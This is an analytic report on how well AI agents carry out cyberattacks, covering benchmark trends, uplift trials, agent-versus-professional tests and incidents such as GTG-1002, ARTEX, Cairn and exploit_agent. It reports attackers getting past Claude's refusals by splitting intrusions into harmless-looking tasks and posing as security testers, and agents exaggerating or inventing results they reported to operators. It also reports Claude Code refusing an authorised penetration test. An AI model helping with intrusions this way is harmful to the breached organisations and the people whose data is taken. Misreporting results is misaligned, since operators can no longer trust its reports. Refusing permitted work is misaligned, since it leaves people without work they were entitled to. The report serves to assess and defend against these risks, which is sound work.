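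In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. At that rate the horizon would grow nearly sixfold in a year, compared with nearly threefold at the earlier rate. The new estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

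Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the trend line. The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours. Going from 16 minutes to 12 hours requires about five and a half doublings, which would take about 26 months at the February rate. But Mythos Preview, released a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5, solved all six of the tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt.

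AISI says it can't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Its longest tasks are also becoming too easy to measure the newest models. A model that solves them every time might have a horizon of 12 hours or of 50, and the set has no tasks long enough to show which. This is partly why AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without it, the newest models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. The limit understates what they can do, but it keeps the comparison with older models fair.

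Other groups have found similar rates. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks from data collected by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models against ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. This agreement gives the estimates some support, but all three rest on much the same method and on tasks with a clear end that a program can check. If agents improve faster on such tasks than on messier work, all three would overstate progress at real intrusions.

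### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

AI companies also judge their own models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, for several kinds of risk, and requires stronger safeguards at each. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 3 September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirmed the rating, which no earlier OpenAI model had received.

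OpenAI says the rating means that Astra, if properly equipped, can find previously unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" and work out how to exploit them, all without human guidance. The rating is a judgement about what the model could do in an attacker's hands, not about how likely an attack is or what an ordinary customer can get the released product to do.

The rating determines how OpenAI must handle the model, even inside the company. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of Astra, monitored all its tool use and set up alerts so that staff could stop it. The company also paused any internal work that didn't meet the new rules. Before the release, OpenAI said that only a group of testers would have access to the most advanced hacking capabilities at first.

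OpenAI sets the threshold, runs many of the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it, so the rating deserves some caution. A company might exaggerate to advertise a powerful product, or play down a result that would delay a launch. This rating had drawbacks for OpenAI, which makes exaggeration less likely. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since better prompts or longer runs could reveal more.

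Irregular's results support part of the rating. Astra found and exploited several zero-days in widely used products, which is the core of what OpenAI describes. But Irregular also reports that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This doesn't contradict the rating, because a system can be well protected without having every available defence. Still, the evidence that Astra can find new flaws is stronger than the evidence that it can get through "many well-protected systems".

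### Targets that don't fight back

AISI's simulated networks all lack active defenders and many of the security tools that a company would normally run. Agents can also set off alarms without penalty. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but that nobody can tell from these tests whether it could attack a well-defended one.

Another problem with ranges is that they are built to be solved. Designers put the flaws there, so an agent that keeps looking will eventually look in the right place. A real network may have no way through, and the agent has to decide when to give up.

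Irregular's FrontierCyber tests deal with this second problem. They use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws, and the testers can verify whether the agent has reached its assigned goal. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
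| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are predictions, and they don't match how hard the challenges were for the models. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The results at the top of the difficulty scale are more informative, since both models scored zero there.

Astra found new flaws, including one in a widely used open-source database that let it run commands on the server. It also broke into a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw. These results largely answer the complaint that agents succeed only because someone has planted a flaw for them, but they don't show what happens when someone notices the attack.

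Mamun and colleagues tested agents on an isolated Windows network that more closely resembled a working company's, with several machines, separate zones and antivirus-type protection. The agents started with a foothold inside the network and had to move from machine to machine until they could read a protected file. In some runs they worked entirely alone, in others they first wrote their own plan, and in the rest they followed a plan written by experts. Agents completed more tasks with the expert plans but failed often in all three arrangements. They wrote commands that broke easily, mishandled passwords and other credentials, and lost track of what they had already done.

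Expert plans helped the agents, which suggests that they had trouble both choosing what to do and doing it. Some of the failures came from instability in the test network, so they don't all count against the agents. The network had protective software but no human team responding to the attack, so the study tests only part of the objection.

*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) measured how much attention agents attract, using 14 scenarios based on mistakes that agents had made in real, authorised security tests. Across 771 runs with eight models, agents completed the task 68% of the time. They did so discreetly in 44% of runs and carelessly in 24.5%, for example by leaking a password they had found or changing real users' accounts. No model completed the task discreetly in more than 54% of its runs.

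These figures describe the agents' default behaviour, because the prompt didn't ask them to be discreet. A criminal could ask, but that might not help much, because Dawson and Wood report that agents in real security tests made such mistakes even after explicit instructions. A panel of three language models decided what counted as careless, and the team has not yet checked the panel's verdicts against human experts. Some of the mistakes were also more destructive than noticeable, since an agent may delete a customer's data without tripping an alarm.

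METR reached a similar view using benchmarks and open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, says that when progress was easy to verify, as it is in finding vulnerabilities, agents could complete projects that take experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting an adversary's actions.

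Steinhardt's point that models can practise exploits because success is easy to check may explain the pattern. It is much harder to score whether a defender would have noticed, so models get less practice at avoiding detection. Dawson and Wood similarly suggest that training rewards successful attacks without penalising the traces they leave, but they have not tested this. Results on Irregular's shorter tasks also fit the explanation. Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from Sol's 85%, but only 52% on evading detection, up from 51%. If this explanation is right, the gap could close once somebody builds a good automatic defender for models to practise against. AISI is already adding active defences to its ranges to test for this.

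For now, agents' poor stealth protects some victims much more than others. A large bank pays people to watch its network around the clock, and they would probably have time to shut out a clumsy agent. The dental practice has nobody watching, so even if its computers record the intrusion, the office manager may not look at the records until the patient files are gone. AISI's undefended range is therefore a fairly good model of the practice, though the practice may not have a flaw at every stage, and a poor model of the bank.

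An attacker with many possible targets can also tolerate frequent failure. Suppose an agent would break into 30% of networks if nobody responded, and defenders stop nine in ten of the attacks that would have succeeded. Its success rate falls to 3%, which is too low to rely on against one chosen company but still means 30 break-ins if it tries a thousand small businesses. This calculation assumes that each business defends itself alone. If the first few to catch the agent share what they saw, others can block it, and a careless agent leaves more evidence to share.

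## Do agents make unskilled people dangerous, and how do they compare with experts?

An attacker who tries a thousand small businesses can tolerate an agent that usually fails, but someone still has to run the agent, so the number of possible attackers depends on how much skill that takes. Most benchmarks are poor evidence of the skill needed because no person takes part in them. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) pointed out early that attackers were mostly asking chat assistants technical questions or getting help with broken code, while many benchmarks tested whether a model could solve a long problem by itself.

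### What an uplift trial measures

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, because those who choose to use it may already be keener or more skilled than those who don't. The uplift is $p_1 - p_0$, where $p_1$ is the share who finish the task with AI and $p_0$ is the share who finish without it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used this design with novices on eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks.

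A model can help people more or less than its benchmark score suggests. A model that solves 90% of the tasks gives no uplift to people who would have solved them anyway, while one that fails every task on its own might still get someone past the one step where they were stuck.

### A trial with chatbots and a re-test with an agent

The largest of these trials in hacking is one that RAND, a non-profit research institute, ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 participants, ranging from novices to people with technical backgrounds. Half could use leading chatbots of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants had up to eight hours for three chains of tasks, each making up a whole attack.

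On the easiest chain, novices' completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI than without it, and technical participants' was 5 points higher. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimated effects of AI were generally not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced them.

The chatbots may still have helped, because a trial of that size could easily miss a real uplift of 18 percentage points. If half the participants were novices, with about 39 using AI and 39 not, and around half of them finished, the margin of error on the uplift would be $1.96\sqrt{2 \times 0.25/39} \approx 0.22$, or 22 percentage points. The apparent advantage of novices over technical participants is even less certain, since it combines the errors of two estimates.

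AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", and think AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, without making them better at every later step. Refusals slowed people down. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-up messages.

A smaller study, *Script Kiddie Uplift* by Che, Poveda and colleagues, found much the same pattern. It tested whether code written by mid-2025 models helped 38 novices with eight simple attacks. ("Script kiddie" is slang for an attacker who runs other people's tools without much understanding.) Participants with the code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, which compared the effect across tasks, found an effect in the same direction,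 but it was not significant. So the chatbots of 2025 probably moved beginners about one step further, far short of a completed intrusion.

Four weeks after the RAND trial appeared, the same institute published a much more alarming result. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the models Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers did little except deal with hung processes.

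The title goes further than the experiment, which included no novices. The inference from agent to novice is still fairly strong. If beginners almost never finish the harder chains alone, and an agent finishes them on a plain request, a beginner who hands over the whole job should get most of the agent's success. The beginner would still have to install the agent, notice when it has stalled and avoid giving it instructions that make things worse. Sperisen and colleagues accept that installation may still put some people off. Every target was also possible to break into, as on AISI's ranges.

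The re-test differed from the human trial in other ways. One model found a machine that another model had already partly broken into, and saved time and money by building on that work. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning about break-ins that victims only half clean up, but it also gave at least one run a head start. The re-test also used newer models and ran them as agents instead of chatbots, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

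The obvious next experiment is a randomised trial of novices using agents. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) comes closest. It follows a student with no hacking experience who used an agent framework, but a case study of one person can't establish an average effect.

### How much a beginner still has to do

In 2025, Forescout researchers gave 50 models two tasks that involved finding a flaw in a piece of code and two that involved building an exploit. The models failed the flaw-finding tasks 48% and 55% of the time and the exploit tasks 66% and 93% of the time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMs Fall Short in Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation*. A year later, Forescout repeated the tasks with eight models running as agents, using prompts that imitated an inexperienced attacker. All eight found both flaws, four built the simpler exploit, and two, including the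 open-weight model Kimi K2.5, built the harder one.

The raw comparison exaggerates the progress because the 50 models of 2025 included poor ones sold on criminal forums, while the eight of 2026 were mostly updates of the previous year's best. Five developers have a model in both years of Forescout's side-by-side table. Among those developers' models, the number that built the simpler exploit fell from three in 2025 to two in 2026, and the number that built the harder one fell from two to one.

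But in 2025 a researcher had to coax each exploit out of the model in conversation, while in 2026 the agents worked alone after the first prompt. OpenAI's newer model refused both exploit tasks, so the tests didn't measure its ability. Google's newer model did worse than its predecessor on the harder task, and Forescout suspects this was because nobody was correcting its small mistakes. Across these five developers, the clearest improvement was that the person had less to do, which is the improvement that matters most to a beginner.

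Beginners would still have trouble finding flaws. When Forescout asked the eight agents for a critical flaw in OpenNDS, a real program, five never found one. Four of those five, including Kimi K2.5, which had built both exploits, reported nonexistent flaws on every run. Even Claude Opus 4.6 was right on only three of five runs. An expert can check such a report, but a beginner may spend days on a nonexistent flaw unless the agent tests the attack itself.

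### Against ten professionals on a live network

The best direct comparison with experts is a Stanford-led study, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission. In the study, ten professionals and several agents looked for flaws in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Both groups started with a student's level of access, and the comparison covered ten hours of work.

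The team built a harness, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models and a separate component checks their findings before submission. One version used a mixture of models, mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the other used only GPT-5. The team also entered existing agents, including OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which is a later product than the 2021 model of the same name.

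Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and for severity, with 8 severity points for a critical flaw and 1 for an informational one. Participants lost some of the difficulty points if they confirmed a flaw without exploiting it. The formula had no deduction for false alarms.

| Entrant | Place | Findings reported | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
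| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2 | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 13 | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The ARTEMIS team designed the scoring formula, but the mixed version's second place doesn't depend much on it. The mixed version would still come second on severity alone, and third on difficulty alone or on the number of valid findings. However, only ten professionals took part, and a different ten could have changed its rank by several places. The winner had also studied the network from outside before the timed test began.

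The version of the agent that came second, ahead of nine of ten professionals, cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. Summaries of the study often attribute that result to the $18 version, which came seventh. Over ten hours, both versions still cost less per valid finding than the professionals would have at $60 an hour. The better version cost about $66 per finding and the cheaper one about $30, compared with about $87 for the professionals. These figures leave out the cost of the people who watched the agents throughout, and they count a trivial finding the same as a critical one.

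The same model performed very differently depending on the harness. On a large network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent, a simpler harness. On Cybench, a set of CTF challenges, its scores in the two harnesses were nearly equal, at 48.6% and 45.9%. So a CTF score would not have shown most of ARTEMIS's advantage on the large network, where an agent has to keep track of many leads for hours. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes. Claude Code refused the task, although one of the models it runs on took part inside ARTEMIS without refusing.

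A person with a browser would have caught many of the false alarms. ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with default passwords because the server returned a success code, but the server had only sent it back to the login page. It also struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a web page that gave control of a Windows machine, while ARTEMIS reported minor faults in the same product and moved on. However, both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server with encryption so outdated that modern browsers refused to open it, and none of the professionals did.

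When Lin and colleagues later gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found all four at least once. They conclude that it had more trouble recognising a flaw than exploiting one. Koyalwar found the reverse on practice websites, where agents usually attacked the right flaw but failed to complete the attack. The setting may explain the difference, because finding the right place to look is much harder among 8,000 machines than on one site.

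The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. A professional test usually lasts one or two weeks, and a longer contest might have favoured the people, who were more likely to follow one flaw deeper into the network. On the other hand, all the models date from 2025, and scores on AISI's cyber ranges have risen a good deal since.

Hacking contests give larger samples but less control. In November 2025, Hack The Box, a company that runs contests and training, gave the same 36 challenges to 120 teams with agents and 958 without them. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others overall, but only 1.69 times in the top 5%. The only team to finish all 36 was human, and the best AI team solved 32. Mitchell's *Agentic AI boosts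 elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports what seems to be the opposite pattern in the same contest, with gains of up to 1.4 times across all teams and up to 4.1 times among elite ones.

The second pair of figures compares how much teams got done in the same time, so the two accounts are probably measuring different things. Strong teams already solve most of the challenges, which limits how many more they can solve but not how much faster they can work. A team that solves 21 of 36 unaided can solve at most about 1.7 times as many with an agent. The teams also chose whether to use agents, so neither comparison shows what an agent would do for a weak team. Hack The Box concludes that the benefit depends on people who can direct agents and check their output. Forescout's false alarms fit that conclusion, though Hack The Box sells training in those skills.

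### Was skill ever the barrier?

Some criminologists doubt that AI agents matter much for crime, because unskilled criminals have long been able to buy a ready-made attack kit, rent a network of hijacked machines or pay someone else for access to a victim. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels and found that AI coding tools mostly helped people who were already skilled. Beginners got little from the tools compared with ready-made scripts, and many valued the company and status of a hacking community as much as the knowledge. Any changes AI had made were mainly in work that criminals had already automated, such as running fake social media accounts.

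RUSI's *Beyond the Hype*, a commentary from the British defence think tank, makes a similar argument about ransomware. Gangs already have more potential victims than they can handle, so an agent that breaks into more organisations would add little to their income. The Cl0p group, for example, apparently had trouble managing all its victims after it used a single flaw to steal data from over a thousand organisations.

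Both arguments explain well how crime has worked so far, but forum posts lag behind what criminals are doing. Hughes and colleagues published in March 2026, so much of what they saw concerned chatbots like those that gave RAND's novices so little help. Forescout, which also follows criminal forums, reports that scepticism about AI gave way within a year to experienced members coaching newcomers in how to use it. People who get what they need from an agent may also have less reason to post.

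A kit also contains only the attacks its maker put into it. It may well include the right exploit if the dental practice's booking site runs on common software, but it fails if a local developer wrote the site. A beginner with only a kit is then stuck, while an agent can read the pages, guess at the flaw and write an attack for that site. Hiring a person who can do this costs more than $20 and means trusting a criminal.

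Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a beginner who used agents to hack companies. Researchers at OALABS recovered over 1,000 of his agent sessions from a hacked server. He often gave instructions as vague as "recon this", and Claude researched the target, wrote the exploit and collected the data. He was careless enough to ask the same agent to edit his CV, which included his full name. The logs show at least 14 breached companies but don't show that he made any money. The agents refused most often when he asked how to profit from the data, though he eventually got a list of ideas.

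His case supports both sides. The agent supplied the technical skill he lacked, but he still had to turn the stolen data into money. Agents may help with that too, since RUSI describes a gang that used a language model to search stolen files for leverage over a victim. The argument about profit also applies only to attackers who want money. A former employee with a grudge against the dental practice doesn't need to cash out or join a criminal forum, and may never have known how to buy a kit, so skill may well have been the main barrier for that person.

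## What have criminals and states done with agents so far?

The beginner who breached 14 companies kept telling his agents what to do. Other attackers have delegated more. In the known cases from 2025 and 2026, human involvement ranges from approving each major step to typing a few lines and letting the agents run for weeks.

### A spying campaign in which people approved the main steps

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that a criminal had used Claude Code in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. According to Semafor's *Hackers use Anthropic's AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt* (2025), the hacker used the agent to research victims, break into networks, pick out data worth taking and write the threats. A person directed the operation throughout.

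The next month, Anthropic detected a campaign in which people did much less of the work. It named the attackers GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group attacked about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into "a handful" of them.

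The attackers built a framework that split each intrusion into small technical jobs and passed them to separate instances of Claude. A single job, such as checking whether a password works, looks harmless when the rest of the intrusion is hidden. The attackers also claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy.

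People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords inside a network, and the final choice of data to take. The approvals took little time. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and getting in through it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes on the review. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database and the operator spent five to 20 minutes.

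Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It based this partly on the pace of the requests, which peaked at several a second, far too fast for a person typing each command. But the percentage doesn't show how much the attack depended on people. The agents could have done nearly everything alone if the approvals were a formality, but the operators' 10% to 20% may have been essential if they often caught serious mistakes. *The Wall Street Journal*'s examples of what the operators typed support both possibilities. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, a summary of the dispute from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats two of them, "yes, continue" and "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?"

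Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have passwords that turned out not to work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check whatever it told them, which Anthropic regards as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside researchers disputed much of this account. Anthropic didn't name the victims, explain how it had spotted the attacks or say why it blamed China. China's foreign ministry said the country does not support hacking. Some researchers said that current agents couldn't finish multi-step tasks without help and did little that ordinary hacking tools hadn't done for decades. "The threat actors aren't inventing something new here," wrote the security researcher Kevin Beaumont. Critics also thought that a few successes out of 30 was a poor result for a supposedly new kind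 of threat. The US Congressional Research Service's briefing *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* records doubts about both the campaign's success and its autonomy.

The missing evidence is a serious problem, because an outside investigator with even one victim's logs could have checked part of the story. The success rate is a weaker argument, because a spy agency that gets into five important organisations out of 30 may be quite satisfied, and nobody knows how many a human team would have breached. Both sides accept Anthropic's report that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on free, standard software and built little themselves apart from the framework. Critics infer that familiar defences should still work, while Anthropic expects other groups to copy the method because it needs so little invention.

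### ARTEX, a framework anyone could download

Within a year, attackers no longer had to build their own framework. In July 2026, a developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free tool meant for authorised penetration tests, on GitHub. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX's agents turn it into commands and run them. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects it to one such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) reports that when the FBI examined attackers' installations, it found mostly DeepSeek's Flash models. These are cheap and capable, and the FBI saw no sign of them refusing requests presented as penetration testing. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate.

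The FBI issued its alert about ARTEX on 13 November. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) quotes the FBI as saying that attackers use the tool to automate several phases of an intrusion, "from reconnaissance through data exfiltration" (copying data out of the network). Some attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a victim.

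The known victims of the AI hacking tool ARTEX include three large South Korean banks. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking attacker combined ARTEX with Claude Code and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. In a separate case, South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The suspects allegedly stole about 8.2 million records, mostly using ARTEX.

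An attack on customers of ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers, shows most clearly what ARTEX's agents did and didn't do. In October 2026, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and links to the Chinese state obtained the credentials of several ConnectWise cloud applications. Customers had already given these applications access to their systems, so anyone with the credentials could sign in without an employee's password. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the agents tried the credentials on more than 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 accounts, at one point making over 200 sign-ins in under four minutes. In some of those accounts, the intruders then added their own credentials and changed who had administrator rights.

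It is unclear whether agents also carried out the credential theft that made the break-ins possible. *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says*, a Reuters story published by CNA, reports that the group used ARTEX to compromise ConnectWise itself. But Tom's Hardware says that nobody has established how the group stole the credentials. Huntress, a security company that investigated the break-ins, noticed that the attackers went through the customers in sorted order, a few seconds apart, like "a script working from a target list". A simple program with no language model could have done that part.

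A case that Google reported in September 2026 is similarly ambiguous. In under six hours, agents planned, built and ran a campaign to steal large numbers of passwords and other credentials. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the agents also made the first break-in, to an organisation's cloud system. CyberInsider (2026) attributes that break-in to the attacker, who then gave a chatbot a prompt and prepared instructions.

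Some figures for ARTEX also need care. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) says the ConnectWise attack enabled access to more than 2,250 customers, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026) points out that this is the number of customers whose accounts the attackers tried. Huntress found sign-in activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 customers, and successful sign-ins at more than 300 of those. Reports on Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, differ even more. The Vanguard USA says the group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days, while iAfrica says it attacked more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. Both cite the security company CrowdStrike. Both reports could be right, since nine is a minimum, but the lower figure is safer to rely on.

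### One operator and more than 100 companies

In October 2026, Reuters described a hacker who apparently started with little more than a list of online shops and a short instruction, whereas ConnectWise's attackers already had valuable stolen credentials.

This hacker used Cairn, an open-source platform that coordinates several agents on one problem. Its developer says it was not designed for hacking. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, searched the internet for copies of Cairn whose control panels were open to anyone. He found about two dozen in malicious use and could watch the agents at work. The busiest copy belonged to the Chinese-speaking hacker. Reuters reviewed the activity records itself and identified some of the victims. NDTV published the Reuters story as *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*.

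From 25 September, the hacker used agents to attack shopping sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long and outlined the preferred kinds of attack. The agents attacked more than 1,200 sites in under a month and broke into those of more than 100 companies. They seem to have used both DeepSeek and Claude Code, and Fagerland estimated that this cost about $5,000.

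That is a success rate of about 8% ($100/1{,}200$), at a cost of about $4 per site tried and $50 per successful break-in. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* describes the $5,000 as an estimate rather than a billed amount, but even if the true figure were five times as high, each break-in would have cost only $250. The success rate doesn't seem to have been a fluke, since Realtid's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag*, a Swedish report, gives a typical rate of around 10% for the AI hacking tools that NorForge follows.

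A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours, so one hundred took about 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. An expert might have needed less time per site, but $50 pays for only 50 minutes of an expert's time at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues used to compare agents with professionals.

The agents were sometimes ingenious. When they found no weakness in one large company's main application, they searched for related systems and found a control panel on the open internet with a subtle flaw in how it handled data. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run commands on the server. "It's not script kiddie stuff," said Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades and had assumed that such agents would need some supervision.

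It is unclear how much damage the attacks did. The appliance maker SharkNinja told Reuters that the hackers had reached only a standalone site with product support information. Deere, which makes farm machinery, said it had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed". The engine maker Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a website run by an outside supplier. Companies have an interest in playing down a breach, but Reuters couldn't establish how much data was taken, if any.

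These accounts fit the FBI's statement that ARTEX works especially well on systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals and old services. An agent that breaks into a large company through one of these systems may find nothing valuable. If only one in ten of the breached sites led to anything worth stealing, each useful break-in would cost $500 instead of $50. However, TechRadar reports that the hacker apparently wanted lasting access to shopping and payment systems in order to steal later, so a breach that looks minor in October could still become expensive.

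The count of more than 100 also seems to rest largely on Cairn's records. Only a handful of companies responded to Reuters, and agents sometimes report false successes, as the GTG-1002 attackers discovered. Fagerland watched many of the attacks as they happened, so the count is probably close, but nobody has published confirmation for each company.

### From patch to attack with no person in between

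The Cairn operator gave the agents an assignment, but Google found a system that looked for its own openings. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes a shift among attackers from basic prompting to frameworks in which several agents work autonomously. Its main example is exploit_agent, which Google's analysts found on a server that its operator had left open to the internet.

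The software continuously compares the code of a popular web application before and after a patch, works out which flaw the patch fixed, drafts an exploit for that flaw, and launches it against sites that still run the old version. No person approves any of these steps, whereas in the GTG-1002 campaign an operator had to approve the move to active exploitation.

Google's Kelli Vanderlee told Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, that this was the first time her team had found an attacker automating all of the work of finding a flaw, writing the exploit and breaking in. In May, the team had seen an attacker use AI only to help find a flaw and write the exploit, according to the magazine's article *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*.

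Headlines have overstated how much of the attack was automated. A person had to build the system, connect it to several language models and presumably choose which applications it watched. The operator seems to have been particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The server also held scripts for use after a break-in, which guess passwords, install back doors and remove rival hackers' back doors, but Google has not said whether agents or a person ran them.

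It is also unclear how well exploit_agent worked. The server held data stolen from victims, so this was more than an experiment. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google gave no number of victims and didn't explicitly establish that one of the system's exploits led to the theft. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that a comment in one of the configuration files called the project a "pilot". The operator could have stolen the data by older methods while the pilot was still running. The discovery is good evidence that someone put the whole chain into operation, but weaker evidence that it succeeded in stealing data.

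### What has changed since February 2026

In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report, a review by a panel of experts, took a position close to that of GTG-1002's critics. According to the report, as quoted by TechInformed, AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, and "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported". The panel cited research in which agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple errors.

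How well that judgement has lasted depends on which stages count as part of the attack.

| Case | Choosing victims | Breaking in | Working inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | People | Agents, after approval | Agents, with approval at key points |
| ConnectWise | Not established | Not established for ConnectWise itself; agents for its customers | At least partly agents |
| Cairn operator | A person, at least for the type of site | Agents | Little reported |
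| exploit_agent | Partly a person, it seems | Agents | Scripts; unclear who ran them |

The Cairn agents carried out dozens of end-to-end attacks, if that means starting with an assigned website and ending with control of its server. By that definition, the statement that nobody had reported one is out of date. None of these four cases clearly qualifies if the attack must also include choosing the target and turning the access into money or intelligence. But language models are starting to help with part of this work. According to Information Age, they helped compile the target lists in an August 2026 campaign against organisations that used the print-management software PaperCut.

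The panel's word "reliably" has proved more accurate, since the Cairn agents failed at about 92% of the sites they tried. Some of those sites may have had no usable flaw, so the figure doesn't measure the agents' skill alone. Such a failure rate is tolerable for an attacker who will accept any online shop but not for a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry, which may partly explain why GTG-1002 kept people involved.

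There have been other cases besides the Cairn operator's. The Israeli security company Gambit reported in August that Russian-speaking extortionists had used Cursor, an AI coding tool, to break into seven organisations. In September, it described another series of attacks in which agents helped breach 25 companies. These numbers are small compared with all the break-ins in a year, but in February there were hardly any comparable cases.

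### Old tricks, noisy tools and people with something to sell

Most of the techniques in these cases were old, and some of the old defences worked. Storm-0940's agents made more than 151,000 password guesses against 327 accounts at eight organisations, and all of them failed. Automatic lockouts blocked almost 98% of the attempts. The stolen ConnectWise credentials got past this defence because they involved no guessing, and they would also have done so if a person had used them. The agents added speed, since a person could not have tried the credentials on 200 accounts in four minutes, although Huntress's remark suggests that an ordinary script could have.

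So the sceptics have a good case about ConnectWise, but a weaker one about the Cairn attacks, where the agents had to find a different way into each site and adapt when something failed. The kinds of flaw were familiar, but until recently, searching 1,200 sites for them required a skilled and patient person.

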